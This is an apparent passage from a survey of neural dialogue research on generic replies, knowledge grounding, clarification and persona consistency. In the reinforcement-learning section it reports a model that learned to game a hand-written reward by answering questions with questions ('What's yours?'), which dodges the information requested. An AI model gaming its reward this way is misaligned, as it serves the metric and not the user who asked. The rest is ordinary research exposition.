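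Their main result concerns the choice of words. If a message has $K$ different replies, the average log-probability that a model can give them is at most about $\log(1/K)$, because the replies have to share a total probability of 1 and the average is highest when each gets $1/K$. For the six replies about *Metropolis*, the limit is $\log(1/6)$, or about −1.79 in natural logarithms. With a single valid reply, it is $\log 1 = 0$, the maximum for any log-probability. The same limit holds for the choice of words alone, provided the replies use different sets of words.

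Wu and colleagues reach the limit by a longer route with several weak steps:

- They treat the words of a reply as independent once the message is known, so that "Fritz" does not make "director" any likelier.
- They count a word once even when it occurs in several replies, although shared words are the very thing the argument is about.
- They assume that all replies have the same length and that a word occurs about once on average across the replies to a message. In the *Metropolis* example the average is 1.32.

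The simple argument does not depend on any of these assumptions, so the limit still holds. But it shows only that messages with many replies are harder to learn. The separate claim that common words benefit rests on the argument that a network does best when it favours words that recur across replies.

Wu and colleagues' argument about word order is weaker. They claim that once the words are fixed, the message has little further influence, so the network mostly arranges them grammatically. This is plausible, but the proof assumes fixed constants for how often words occur. It also counts generic replies that use only some of the words in $S(y)$, even though a reply with that word set must, by definition, use them all.

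Their training set contains nearly six million exchanges from the Chinese social network Douban. Of its messages, 70% have one recorded reply, 24% have two and only 6% have more. This is a larger difficulty for the argument, because $K$ is 1 for most messages and the limit disappears. The argument holds only if $K$ counts the replies that people could have given, or did give to similar messages, and that number cannot be read directly from the corpus.

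*Jam or Cream First?* (2022) removes the limit in translation by scoring each candidate word separately, so two correct words can both have a probability near 1 instead of dividing it between them. BLEU scores rose by 1% to 9% across six translation directions.

Wu and colleagues instead added a penalty to training whenever a reply drawn at random from the corpus scored nearly as high as the real one, or higher. Three annotators rated the replies to 100 messages. They judged 27.0% of replies relevant and informative with ordinary training, 28.2% with mutual-information re-ranking, and 36.4% with the training penalty. This suggests that changing what a network learns does more than re-scoring its output. It is not clear evidence for the one-to-many diagnosis, though, because a generic reply is probable after almost any message, and the penalty therefore discourages it however many valid replies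 the message has. The annotators also rejected 52.5% of the ordinary model's replies as irrelevant or ungrammatical, so generic replies were not the main failure in that test.

### Removing the messages with too many replies

If varied replies confuse a network, removing the most varied cases from the training data should help. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, score each message $s$ by the entropy of its recorded replies $t$:

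$$H(s) = -\sum_{t} p(t \mid s)\,\log_2 p(t \mid s).$$

A message that always gets the same reply has an entropy of zero. If "What did you do today?" occurs three times with three different replies, each reply has a probability of 1/3, so the entropy is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58. The filter drops all three exchanges because this is above its threshold of 1. If two of the three replies were identical, the entropy would be about 0.92 and the exchanges would stay.

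Entropy can also be calculated for replies, and it is high for a reply such as "I don't know", which follows many different messages. Csaky and colleagues tried filtering by message, by reply and by either, which removed 5.64%, 6.98% and 12.2% of the exchanges in DailyDialog, respectively. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that has since replaced recurrent networks, on each filtered version of the data and scored its replies with 17 automatic metrics, including length, BLEU and distinct-n.

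Filtering by reply worked best. When they stopped training at the usual point, where error on held-out data is lowest, it beat no filtering on 16 of the 17 metrics, and the average reply grew from 8.6 to 10.9 words. Filtering by message was worse than no filtering on 11 metrics and better on only four. This fits poorly with the one-to-many view, because filtering by message is the method that removes the one-to-many cases. Filtering by reply removes the generic replies, so the simplest explanation is that a network trained on fewer stock phrases produces fewer of them. When they trained for 150 passes through the data, far past the usual stopping point, filtering by message did beat no filtering on 13 metrics, but by small margins.

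The agreement of so many metrics is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a test on Twitter conversations, human replies picked at random from the training data scored higher than the trained models on some measures of similarity to the real reply. Csaky and colleagues left an extensive human evaluation to future work. The gains were smaller on film scripts and Twitter. Khayrallah and Sedoc later re-ran the filter on DailyDialog at the same threshold.

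The filter also misses most of what it is meant to catch because it compares exact strings. Of the 72,000 different messages in DailyDialog, 60,000 have only one reply and therefore an entropy of zero. A message can score high only if it occurs often, so the list of highest scores starts with "yes.", "thank you." and "why?", and has few open questions. Csaky and colleagues tried two methods of grouping messages with similar meanings, so that different ways of asking "How are you?" would count together, but the groups were untidy and neither method did as well as exact matching.

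Other researchers drew the opposite lesson from the same diagnosis and added replies. Zhao and Kawahara (2020), in *Multi-Referenced Training for Dialogue Response Generation*, argue that training on only one reply per message poorly represents the range of things people might say. They used a large pretrained model to generate several more replies for each message, and both automatic and human scores improved. Khayrallah and Sedoc used a paraphraser to supply alternative wordings of the recorded reply, which also raised human ratings. But paraphrases mean roughly the same thing, so they add only the kind of variety found in translation. The gains from paraphrasing therefore suggest that part of the original problem was too little data.

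### Building the choice into the network

The architectural answer to the one-to-many problem is a latent variable, a hidden value that the network picks at random before it writes a reply. Each value is meant to stand for something like a topic or an intention, which then guides the choice of words. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2016), in *A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues*, argue that ordinary networks can vary their replies only word by word, which is the wrong level for deciding what to say. On Twitter conversations, human judges preferred their model to the same network without the latent variable, by 42.0% to 31.9% on short conversations and 41.5% to 29.4% on long ones. The judges also preferred it to a plain recurrent network on long conversations (41.9% to 36.8%), but they preferred the plain network on short ones (42.5% to 32.3%).

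Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi (2017), in *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, compared several replies from each model with several acceptable human replies. Their basic latent-variable model covered more of the acceptable replies than an ordinary network did, but its own replies were no closer to them on average. An ordinary network does well on average closeness by repeating a safe reply. The latent-variable model did better on both measures, by BLEU, only when they also trained it to predict the type of reply, such as a statement or a yes.

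The typical failure of latent-variable models is that the decoder learns to ignore the latent variable. Training penalizes the information the variable carries, and a decoder that predicts each word well from the previous words can avoid the penalty by not using the variable. In a test on ordinary text, Zhao and colleagues measured this penalty at 0.05, so the variable carried almost no information. When they also required the variable to predict which words the text contained, in any order, the penalty rose to 7.41. *Towards Diverse, Relevant and Coherent Open-Domain Dialogue Generation via Hybrid Latent Variables* (2022) argues that the one-to-many problem makes this failure more likely. When a message has several possible replies, a useful latent variable keeps the penalty above zero, while training pushes it towards zero.

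*PLATO* (Bao, He and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest result in favour of latent variables. Its latent variable has 20 possible values, and the system writes one reply for each and returns the one that a trained scorer rates most coherent. On Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker has a short personal profile, human raters scored its replies 1.70 for informativeness, against 1.04 for a version with the same training but no latent variable. On DailyDialog the scores were closer, 1.23 and 1.03. Some of the gain may come from having 20 candidates to choose from. Jiang and de Rijke had objected that earlier models of this kind get their variety from random draws and leave the underlying network as dull as before. That objection applies less to *PLATO*, because its final choice isn't random.

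Lee, Lee and Gan (2025), in *Modeling the One-to-Many Property in Open-Domain Dialogue with LLMs*, consider latent variables largely impractical for today's language models, which are too large to retrain with extra components and often closed to outsiders. Their system still produces several candidates, by prompting a model for five replies that differ in meaning as well as wording. A second model trained on human preferences then picks one. They report that this improved small models' replies by up to 90%. To build examples, they had five different language models answer the same 600 conversations. In one, a speaker has discount tickets for a honeymoon but doesn't say where, and the five models suggest the Maldives, Japan, Fiji, Bali and Hawaii.

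### Curating conversations in 2025 and 2026

Many current collections record people talking to chatbots, and their repetition is of a different kind. Much of it comes from people or programs sending the same prompt template thousands of times with small changes. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports one template that occurs in 81,196 conversations in WildChat, a public log of chats with OpenAI's models. The usual remedy is to filter for seven-word strings that recur too often. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) applies such a filter to a larger version of WildChat, cutting 1,016,665 English conversations to 247,830. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), similar steps leave 415,087 of the 766,545 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log. These filters remove far more than Csaky's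 did, but they count only how often a prompt recurs and don't measure how varied the replies to it are.

The one-to-many concern appears more directly in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. It discards a pair when an automatic scorer rates one reply far above the other, reasoning that large gaps often come from unclear prompts that can be read in several ways. In effect, this removes ambiguous messages, as the entropy filter tried to do, but with a trained scorer instead of counts.

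Other researchers select whole conversations. Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, sort conversations into 1,000 groups by what the user asks and pick representative ones that don't duplicate each other. Within each group, they favour conversations whose answers stay on the user's topic and keep introducing new names and things, which counts against empty replies. They tested two eight-billion-parameter models under ten conditions, including no further training. Across 12 automatic scores, training on their 10,000 selected conversations had an average rank of 1.25 for both models, while training on the full collection ranked 5.67 for one and 7.25 for the other. *ReSURE* (2025) argues that data chosen before training starts cannot be adjusted to what the model is learning, and instead deals with unreliable turns during training. Training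 on the selected conversations also lowered one model's score on one of the four test sets used by Li, Zhang and Ye, where a GPT-4o judge gave it 7.71 out of 10 with no further training and 7.32 afterwards.

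## The view that the model lacks the knowledge and purpose a speaker has

*A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model* (Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues, 2017) opens with two replies to the message "Going to Kusakabe tonight", which is about a restaurant. A neural model replied "Have a great time!", and a person replied "You'll love it! Try omasake, the best in town." The person's reply depends on knowledge of the restaurant that the message doesn't supply. If empty replies usually result from a lack of such knowledge, neither a better score nor cleaner conversations will fix them, because neither supplies what is missing.

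People base their replies on what they know, what they see around them and why they are talking, but a transcript records only their words. In their survey *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023) divide the context of a reply into the dialogue so far, which both parties can see, and private information, such as facts about the world or the speaker. An ordinary sequence-to-sequence model receives only the dialogue. It can store some facts in its weights during training, but Ghazvininejad and colleagues point out that most of the world's knowledge does not appear in any collection of conversations. A network trained on such collections will tend to give evasive replies about any restaurant or book that they seldom mention.

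### How extra information narrows the choice

Extra information should also ease the one-to-many problem. Suppose that "having lunch", "watching movies" and "sleeping" are equally likely answers to "What are you going to do?" The entropy is then 1.58 bits. If the network also learns that the speaker has cinema tickets, the probabilities might become 5%, 90% and 5%. The entropy falls to 0.57 bits, and a specific answer is now clearly the most probable. In general, for a message $S$, a reply $T$ and extra information $F$,

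$$H(T \mid S) = H(T \mid S, F) + I(T; F \mid S).$$

The last term is the mutual information between the reply and the extra information, given the message. It is never negative, so extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average, although a single surprising fact can. The term is zero if the information does not affect what people say. For example, knowing the age of the cinema would not change the probabilities of the three answers.

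### Choosing a content word first

Mou, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence to Backward and Forward Sequences*, suspected that a message may carry too little information for a network to build a good reply from it. Their system therefore chooses one noun for the reply before writing the rest. Using 100 million Chinese exchanges, they measured how strongly each of 2,500 nouns in replies is associated with each word in messages. For a message with the words $w_1$ to $w_n$, the system picks the noun $k$ with the highest value of

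$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(w_i \mid k)}{p(w_i)}.$$

This is pointwise mutual information summed over the words of the message. Suppose (the figures are invented) that "exam" occurs in one message in 10,000, but in one in 100 of the messages whose replies contain "score". Then "exam" adds $\log 100$, or about 4.6, to the total for "score". A word such as "I", which is equally common in both sets of messages, adds nothing.

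An ordinary decoder generates a reply from the first word to the last, so it can't guarantee that the chosen noun will appear. Mou and colleagues used one network to generate backwards from the noun to the start of the reply, and another to complete the reply from that half.

Volunteers scored replies from 0 (bad) to 2 (good). The ordinary sequence-to-sequence model averaged 0.58 and the noun-first system 0.67, both below the borderline score of 1. In direct comparisons, other volunteers preferred the noun-first system 49.3% of the time and the ordinary one 24.7%. When someone reported passing the second round of a university entrance exam, the ordinary model replied "Me too!" and the noun-first system replied "What is your score".

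The noun accounts for the gain, since the same backward-and-forward system scored only 0.46 without it. Including the noun also raised the average information in each of the reply's other characters to 7.42 bits, from 6.97 when the system wrote without a noun. Mou and colleagues conclude that a network can produce concrete content but is unlikely to do so after opening with a common word such as "I".

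That conclusion fits better with the view that the score is at fault than with the view that the model lacks knowledge. The system chooses the noun from the message alone, without consulting outside facts. Its advantages are word statistics from 200 times as many exchanges as the networks were trained on, and a measure that penalises common words. In effect, it applies the mutual information remedy to a single word before the reply is generated.

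### Replies that draw on retrieved text

The system of Ghazvininejad and colleagues does bring in outside facts. It looks for the name of a business in the message, fetches customers' tips about that business from Foursquare, a review site, and keeps the ten whose wording is closest to the message. A second encoder weights each tip by how well it matches the message and adds the weighted sum to the encoding of the message, and the decoder starts from the result. The system learned ordinary talk from 23 million general Twitter conversations and also trained on a million that mentioned a business.

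Both this system and the baseline re-ranked their candidates with a reverse model, so the comparison measures what facts add to the mutual information method. Seven judges compared each of 500 pairs of replies, and their preferences were converted to scores that sum to 1. For informativeness, the system with tips scored 0.521 and the baseline 0.479. For how well the reply suited the message, the scores were 0.505 and 0.495, a difference that could be chance. A version trained on the same business conversations without the tips was no more informative than the baseline, so the small gain in informativeness came from the tips.

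Perplexity on conversations about businesses suggests why. It was 77.6 with the tips and 82.5 without them, an improvement of less than a tenth of a bit per word. The Twitter users had not written their replies with those tips in front of them, so the tips were little help in predicting the replies. The system also used tips in the wrong places. When a user wished for a vegetarian option besides the "shroomburger", one version replied "This is the best j.crew in the world. Try the lemonade!"

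In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) collected conversations in which one of the two people could see relevant knowledge while writing. One paid worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner. The other, the wizard, saw Wikipedia passages that a search system had retrieved for the latest turns, clicked the sentence most useful for the reply, and then wrote the reply without simply repeating that sentence. The collection has 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. The wizards chose a sentence on all but 6.2% of their turns.

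The models then took the wizard's place. They retrieved passages with the same search system, picked a sentence and generated a reply from it and the conversation. The table gives perplexity on the human wizards' replies, using the best version of the model for each kind of knowledge:

| What the model received | Topics seen in training | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 41.8 | 87.0 |
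| The conversation and a sentence the model picked | 46.5 | 84.8 |
| The conversation and the sentence the wizard picked | 23.1 | 32.8 |

As the equation implies, the right sentence makes the reply much easier to predict, especially on new topics, whereas a sentence the model picked hardly helps. The best selection model matched the wizard's choice only about a quarter of the time. Some of its other choices may have been just as good, because several facts can be worth using in a reply to the same message, just as several replies can be suitable.

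People who chatted with the models rated how much they liked the conversation, from 1 to 5. Knowledge raised the average for models that generate their replies from 2.11 to 2.92 on familiar topics, and from 2.54 to 2.93 on new ones. Human partners scored 4.13 and 4.34. The models' replies also overlapped far more with the Wikipedia article than the human partners' did (30.0 against 11.1 on familiar topics, on a hundred-point scale). One user wanted a showerhead with better pressure and, a turn later, was told that "the ancient greeks were the first people to have showers", which is specific and on topic but doesn't help someone choose a showerhead.

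### Two copies of a model in conversation

A reply can therefore contain facts and still lack a purpose. In *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems*, Huang, Zhu and Gao (2020) describe the aim of open-domain dialogue as keeping the user engaged over the long term. This aim is hard to optimise because entertainment, advice and comfort can all serve it.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) tried to specify a conversational aim for a model. Likelihood training ignores how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, and they demonstrated this by having two copies of a model talk to each other. One copy says it is 16. The other asks "16?", and the first replies "I don't know what you are talking about." The second responds "You don't know what you are saying", and the two then repeat these lines indefinitely. The loop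 occurred even though the model used mutual information re-ranking.

Their method was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that outputs that earn a higher reward become more probable. Training started from a network that had learned from about 80 million subtitle pairs. They first used the mutual information score as the reward. Then the two copies held conversations of up to five turns, and each turn $a$ earned a reward made up of three parts:

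- Ease of answering is $r_1 = -\frac{1}{8}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a)$, where $s$ runs over eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and $N_s$ is the number of words in each. It is high when a dull reply is unlikely to follow.
- New information is $r_2 = -\log\cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$, where $h_i$ and $h_{i+1}$ are the network's encodings of two consecutive turns by the same copy. It is close to zero when the second turn repeats the first.
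- Coherence, $r_3$, is the two-directional mutual information score (MMI-bidi) with equal weights on its two terms, each divided by the length of the turn it predicts.

The total reward is $0.25r_1 + 0.25r_2 + 0.5r_3$. The model trained on it sustained conversations for an average of 4.48 turns, against 3.40 for the mutual information model and 2.68 for the ordinary one. Its distinct-1 score was also higher, at 0.017 against 0.011 and 0.0062. The result for conversation length is partly circular, because a conversation counted as over when a copy of the model produced one of eight dull phrases or nearly repeated itself, and the reward penalises almost the same things.

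The human judgments are better evidence. Judges preferred the new model's five-turn conversations 72% of the time and the mutual information model's 12% of the time. They found the new model's single replies easier to answer (52% to 23%), but only slightly better overall (40% to 36%). Rewarding the whole conversation improved the conversation much more than the individual replies. However, the judges read conversations between each model and a copy of itself, so the result is weak evidence of how well the new model would talk with a person.

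The new model also still gets stuck in loops. In the published example, it adds "Why are you asking?" to its answer about being 16, and two sensible turns follow. Then comes "I don't know what you are talking about", one turn later than with the earlier model. In another conversation, two copies of the model repeatedly asked each other's name and age, always answering "Daniel" and "Twelve". The penalty for repetition compares only consecutive turns, so it misses longer cycles.

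The model also learned to end its turns with questions. When asked "What's your full name?", it replied "What's yours?" That reply is easy to answer but gives none of the information requested. Li, Monroe and colleagues concede that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a good conversation, and say that rewards should ideally come from people. Their reward encourages the model to keep the conversation going, but Vinyals and Le had complained that the models lacked the aim of exchanging information.

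### Whether text alone can supply an intent

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), make the stronger claim that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning at all. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and a communicative intent, which is what a speaker uses the expression to achieve, such as informing someone or getting a window opened. These intents concern things outside language. They argue that because text contains only the expressions, a system trained on text alone has no access to the intents, however much text there is.

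"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) imagines two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at statistics, and he learns to predict one person's replies. Then he cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. He has little trouble with small talk, because it is mostly social and needs no connection to the islands. When the other person describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, he replies "Cool idea, great job!" because that reply used to follow similarly worded messages. She may accept this generic reply because she supplies the meaning herself, as ELIZA's users did. When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, he has nothing useful to offer.

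The thought experiment explains how emptiness could go unnoticed until someone needs specific help, but its wider conclusion is open to challenge. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts that a system confined to language can't reach meaning if meaning is a link to the world outside language, but argues that this predicts nothing about tasks carried out entirely in language. Open-domain dialogue by text is such a task. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) grants that the octopus couldn't recognise a real bear, but holds that a language model could in principle master language much as a human user does.

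Bender and Koller expected failures in practice too. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models have done better at working out what speakers intend. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the octopus alongside the finding that models now draw many of the inferences Grice described, such as that a colleague praised only for punctuality may not be highly regarded.

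A formal result from 2026 makes the claim more precise. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, write $M$ for what the speaker means, $U$ for the utterance and $C$ for the context, and split the uncertainty about the meaning as

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$$

This is the earlier equation with the meaning in place of the reply. They assume that people in context usually understand each other, so the first term on the right is small and context would resolve most of the uncertainty. From this they derive a ceiling on how often anyone can recover the meaning from the utterance alone. One test used about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun, as Mandarin allows. The estimated ceiling for recovering the intended pronoun was about 93%. Copying any pronoun that was present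 and otherwise guessing "I" reached 85%, and classifiers trained on the internal states of six models did not do much better.

The ceiling also applies to a person who reads one isolated line, so the result is about missing input rather than a defect peculiar to neural networks. Context in this model includes the speakers' identities and the conversation so far, and an assistant can receive much of that as text. A search tool supplies passages when the assistant needs them, as Dinan's retriever did, and a stored memory can supply what the user said last month. Post-training on human preferences adds what Cheng and Cotterell call a signal about communicative success, which raw text lacks. Bender and Koller had exempted systems whose training data contains such signals.

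Their argument in its original form therefore applies to base models but not to modern assistants with tools. Philosophers still disagree about whether such assistants can perform speech acts such as promising. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites work that denies they can and work that allows them at most assertions. Whether a reply is empty depends less on this question than on whether the system has the information it needs. A tip about the restaurant is useful to the diner even if its source intended nothing.

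### Asking for what is missing

Tools can't supply what only the user knows, so the program has to ask. In *Teaching Machines to Converse*, Jiwei Li also trained question-answering programs that could ask for clarification or a missing fact. In tests with paid workers, these programs did better than ones that could only answer.

Recent assistants guess more often than they ask for clarification. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on six kinds of task, giving the instructions either all at once or over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out, because the models made early assumptions, answered too soon and then relied on those answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions from which the thing referred to had been removed. The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of these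 questions and answered the rest. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the full and the incomplete question, it was right only on the full one in 97 cases and right only on the incomplete one in 20.

Models differ in how often they ask users for missing details. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on office tasks that lacked details and had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came after 43% of GPT-5.2's actions and 50% of Claude's, by which time much of the work might have been based on a guess. Newer models have since replaced all three.

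Failure to notice the gap is only part of the explanation. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, found that a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal states whether a user who shares something wants recognition or an evaluation. This held for all six models he tested and for their base versions, but three of the six did not act on the difference by default. The result for base models counts against the strongest reading of Bender and Koller, since text prediction alone had produced a usable trace of the user's intent. Models can also have difficulty picking the right question. In *QuestBench* (2025), OpenAI's o1-preview chose the question that would supply the missing fact in over 90% of school mathematics problems, but in only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems.

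Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone does not solve this, because models then ask about every request or ask vague questions. They use reinforcement learning with two rewards. One depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other scores each question by how much the user's response raises the log-probability of the correct answer:

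$$\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{conversation}, \text{response}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{conversation}).$$

This again uses pointwise mutual information, now to measure the information gained by asking a question. "What's yours?", the reply that the 2016 reward encouraged, would score zero unless the user's name helped answer the request. But the calculation needs a known correct answer, which casual conversation seldom has.

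## Why chatbots contradict themselves

A transcript also leaves out who is speaking, so a network trained on transcripts represents no particular person. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) asked the same questions in different words to a sequence-to-sequence model trained on 25 million Twitter conversation snippets. The model answered "Where do you live now?" with Los Angeles, "In which city do you live now?" with Madrid, and "In which country do you live now?" with England. Depending on the wording, it gave its age as 16 or 18 and its degree subject as psychology or English literature.

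### A mixture of speakers

The recorded replies come from thousands of people, and a model that has no information about who is replying has to average over them. If $s$ stands for a speaker, the probability of a reply $Y$ to a message $X$ is

$$p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid X)\, p(Y \mid X, s).$$

The first factor is the probability that $s$ is the person answering, and the second is the probability that $s$ would give this reply. The network never computes the sum, but likelihood training pushes its probabilities towards it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 3% of answers to "What is your job?" are "I'm a lawyer" and 2% are "I'm a doctor", while for "What do you do?" the percentages are reversed. A system that returns the more probable of the two will change profession between the two questions, as Vinyals and Le's model did, even with no randomness in decoding. With sampling, the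 answer can change even if the wording stays the same.

The same averaging produces generic replies. Li, Galley and colleagues describe the most probable reply as a consensus of the people in the training data. That consensus is often vague, and when it is specific, nothing keeps it consistent with the other specific answers. They point out that "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent consensus answer to "Are you pregnant?", whereas "I'm pregnant" fits only a speaker who also says she is a woman.

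Averaging explains why the model has no settled answer to begin with, but not why it abandons an answer it has just given. Once "I'm a lawyer" is in the conversation, nearly all the weight in the sum ought to shift to lawyers. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) found in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* that likelihood training doesn't reliably produce this shift. They gave a transformer a remark ending "I do not like running though" and measured how well it predicted two continuations. "I love running" had a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, so the model rated the contradiction as more likely. Over the whole test, contradictory continuations had a perplexity of 12.5 and unrelated but harmless ones 36.7. Li, Roller and colleagues attribute this partly to shared words, because a contradiction often repeats most of the sentence it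 contradicts.

### Three things a reply can contradict

- **A stated persona.** A chatbot whose profile includes a love of country music replies that it hates country music.
- **An earlier turn.** In a published conversation, a chatbot describes itself as a stay-at-home mother and, in its next turn, has no children yet.
- **A fact about the user.** A user mentions coming from Shanghai, and the chatbot replies that it is from Beijing and that they come from the same city. Huang and colleagues, who give this example, class it as a failure to understand the user.

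The model can avoid the last two of these failures by using what is already in the conversation. A persona, however, has to come from outside it. Galetzka and colleagues argue that without such private information, the dialogue itself would have to contain everything that keeps a speaker consistent.

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) counts two statements as contradictory if they logically conflict or if the same person would be unlikely to make both. One person could be both a lawyer and a doctor, for example, but a listener would find it strange to hear someone claim to be both.

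### Giving the model a speaker

Li, Galley and colleagues gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. The decoder combines the user's vector with its running state at every word. Users who reply in similar ways end up with similar vectors, even without labels for age or country. If one British-sounding user has said they live in the UK, the model becomes more likely to generate a similar answer for another British-sounding user who was never asked where they live.

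Speaker vectors lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2. To test consistency, the researchers wrote 24 pairs of questions with linked answers, such as the country and the city someone lives in, and generated answers for 20 speakers. Five judges compared each pair of answers with a pair from a model without vectors. Leaving out ties, the speaker model was more consistent in 56.7% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. Clear preferences were rare, at 6.1% for the speaker model and 1.6% for the other. In the answers generated for one sample user, the user lives in Jakarta, comes from England, and has two different ages and two different degree subjects. The researchers called the gains "not spectacular".

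The vectors may also have made replies less empty. BLEU rose from 0.92 to 1.12 with ordinary likelihood decoding, and from 1.41 to 1.66 with mutual information re-ranking. Li, Galley and colleagues report these as gains of 21.7% and 11.7%, and conclude that a persona helps more when nothing else counteracts bland replies. But the second gain is 17.7% when calculated from their scores, so the difference is too small to support that conclusion strongly.

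A speaker vector requires dozens of recorded exchanges from the same person, and nobody can read or edit it. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018), in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, used text instead. Paid workers wrote 1,155 profiles of at least five short sentences, such as "I am a vegetarian" and "I like swimming". Other workers then chatted in pairs, each playing the person described in a profile. Their 162,064 turns make up the Persona-Chat dataset. A model trained on it receives its profile along with the conversation.

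To stop models from simply matching words, Zhang and colleagues also had workers rewrite the profiles, so that "My father worked for Ford" might become "My dad worked in the car industry". One model, asked to pick the real next turn from 20 candidates, succeeded 31.8% of the time without a profile, 50.9% with the original profile and 35.4% with the rewritten one. Most of the original profile's benefit therefore came from words it shared with the correct reply.

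Workers also chatted with the models, 100 conversations for each, and rated them from 1 to 5. Afterwards they tried to pick the partner's profile out of two. One model chose its replies from the training set and the other generated them:

| Partner | Consistency | Engagingness | Worker picked the right profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing model, no profile | 3.36 | 3.88 | 59% |
| Choosing model, with profile | 3.44 | 3.50 | 81% |
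| Generating model, no profile | 2.98 | 3.18 | 51% |
| Generating model, with profile | 3.14 | 3.13 | 72% |
| Human | 4.36 | 4.25 | 95% |

The profile clearly affected what the models said, since workers could recognise it. The ratings varied so widely that the small gains in consistency could be chance. The choosing model's drop in engagingness is larger and probably real.

A likely reason for the loss is that a model required to follow a profile recites it. Workers did the same in an early trial, talking about their assigned characters so much that Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to ask questions as well as answer them. The researchers also tried to guess the human partner's profile from the model's half of the conversation. This worked better when the model had no profile, perhaps because it spent more of its turns responding to the other person. A reply can match the profile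 and still be empty in Grice's sense if it ignores what the partner has just brought up.

### Detecting contradictions

A second model can check whether a chatbot's replies contradict its profile. Welleck and colleagues trained such a model on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They labelled each Persona-Chat profile sentence with a simple fact, such as (I, have pet, dog), and linked chat turns to the same facts. They treated sentences that share a fact as entailing each other, and created contradictions by swapping the relation, the object or a number. This gave about 310,000 training pairs. On pairs whose labels human annotators had confirmed, the best detector was right 92% of the time, compared with 47% for a detector trained on image captions.

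The detector then re-ranks the candidate replies. If $s_i$ is the dialogue model's score for candidate $i$, and $c_i$ is the detector's highest confidence that the candidate contradicts a profile sentence (zero if it finds no contradiction), the new score is

$$s_i - \lambda\,(s_1 - s_k)\,c_i,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_k$ are the scores of the top candidate and of the candidate in place $k$. Welleck and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ and $k = 10$.

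In the published example, the profile includes "i love country music". The top candidate, "yes . i do not like country though", scores 0.261, and the best candidate that fits the profile scores 0.185. The detector classifies the top candidate as almost certainly a contradiction, so $c_1$ is about 1. If the tenth candidate scores 0.10 (an invented figure), the penalty is 0.261 − 0.10 = 0.161. This lowers the contradiction's score to 0.10, so the candidate that fits the profile, still at 0.185, now ranks first.

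On test examples about possessions, where ten of the 31 candidate replies were deliberately added contradictions, re-ranking cut the share of contradictory top choices from 32.5% to 9.0%. The effect was smaller in live conversation, where workers marked 23% of the original model's turns as contradictions and 19% after re-ranking. Adjusted for how strict each worker was, the figures were 25% and 16%. The method checks replies only against the profile, so it would miss the contradiction in the example of the mother without children.

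*I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) covers contradictions between a speaker's latest turn and their earlier ones. Workers added one or two turns to existing conversations between people so that the last turn contradicted something the same speaker had said. This produced 17,713 examples in a collection called DECODE. The best detector compares the latest turn with each earlier turn by that speaker and keeps the highest contradiction score. It was 93% accurate on conversations of the same kind and 85% accurate on conversations between people and chatbots.

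A detector that read the whole conversation at once did better on the first test (97%) and much worse on the second (70%). When Nie and colleagues deleted the turns that the last turn contradicted, the detector still reported a contradiction about two-thirds of the time. It had evidently learned to recognize how workers write contradictory sentences, without comparing those sentences with the earlier turns.

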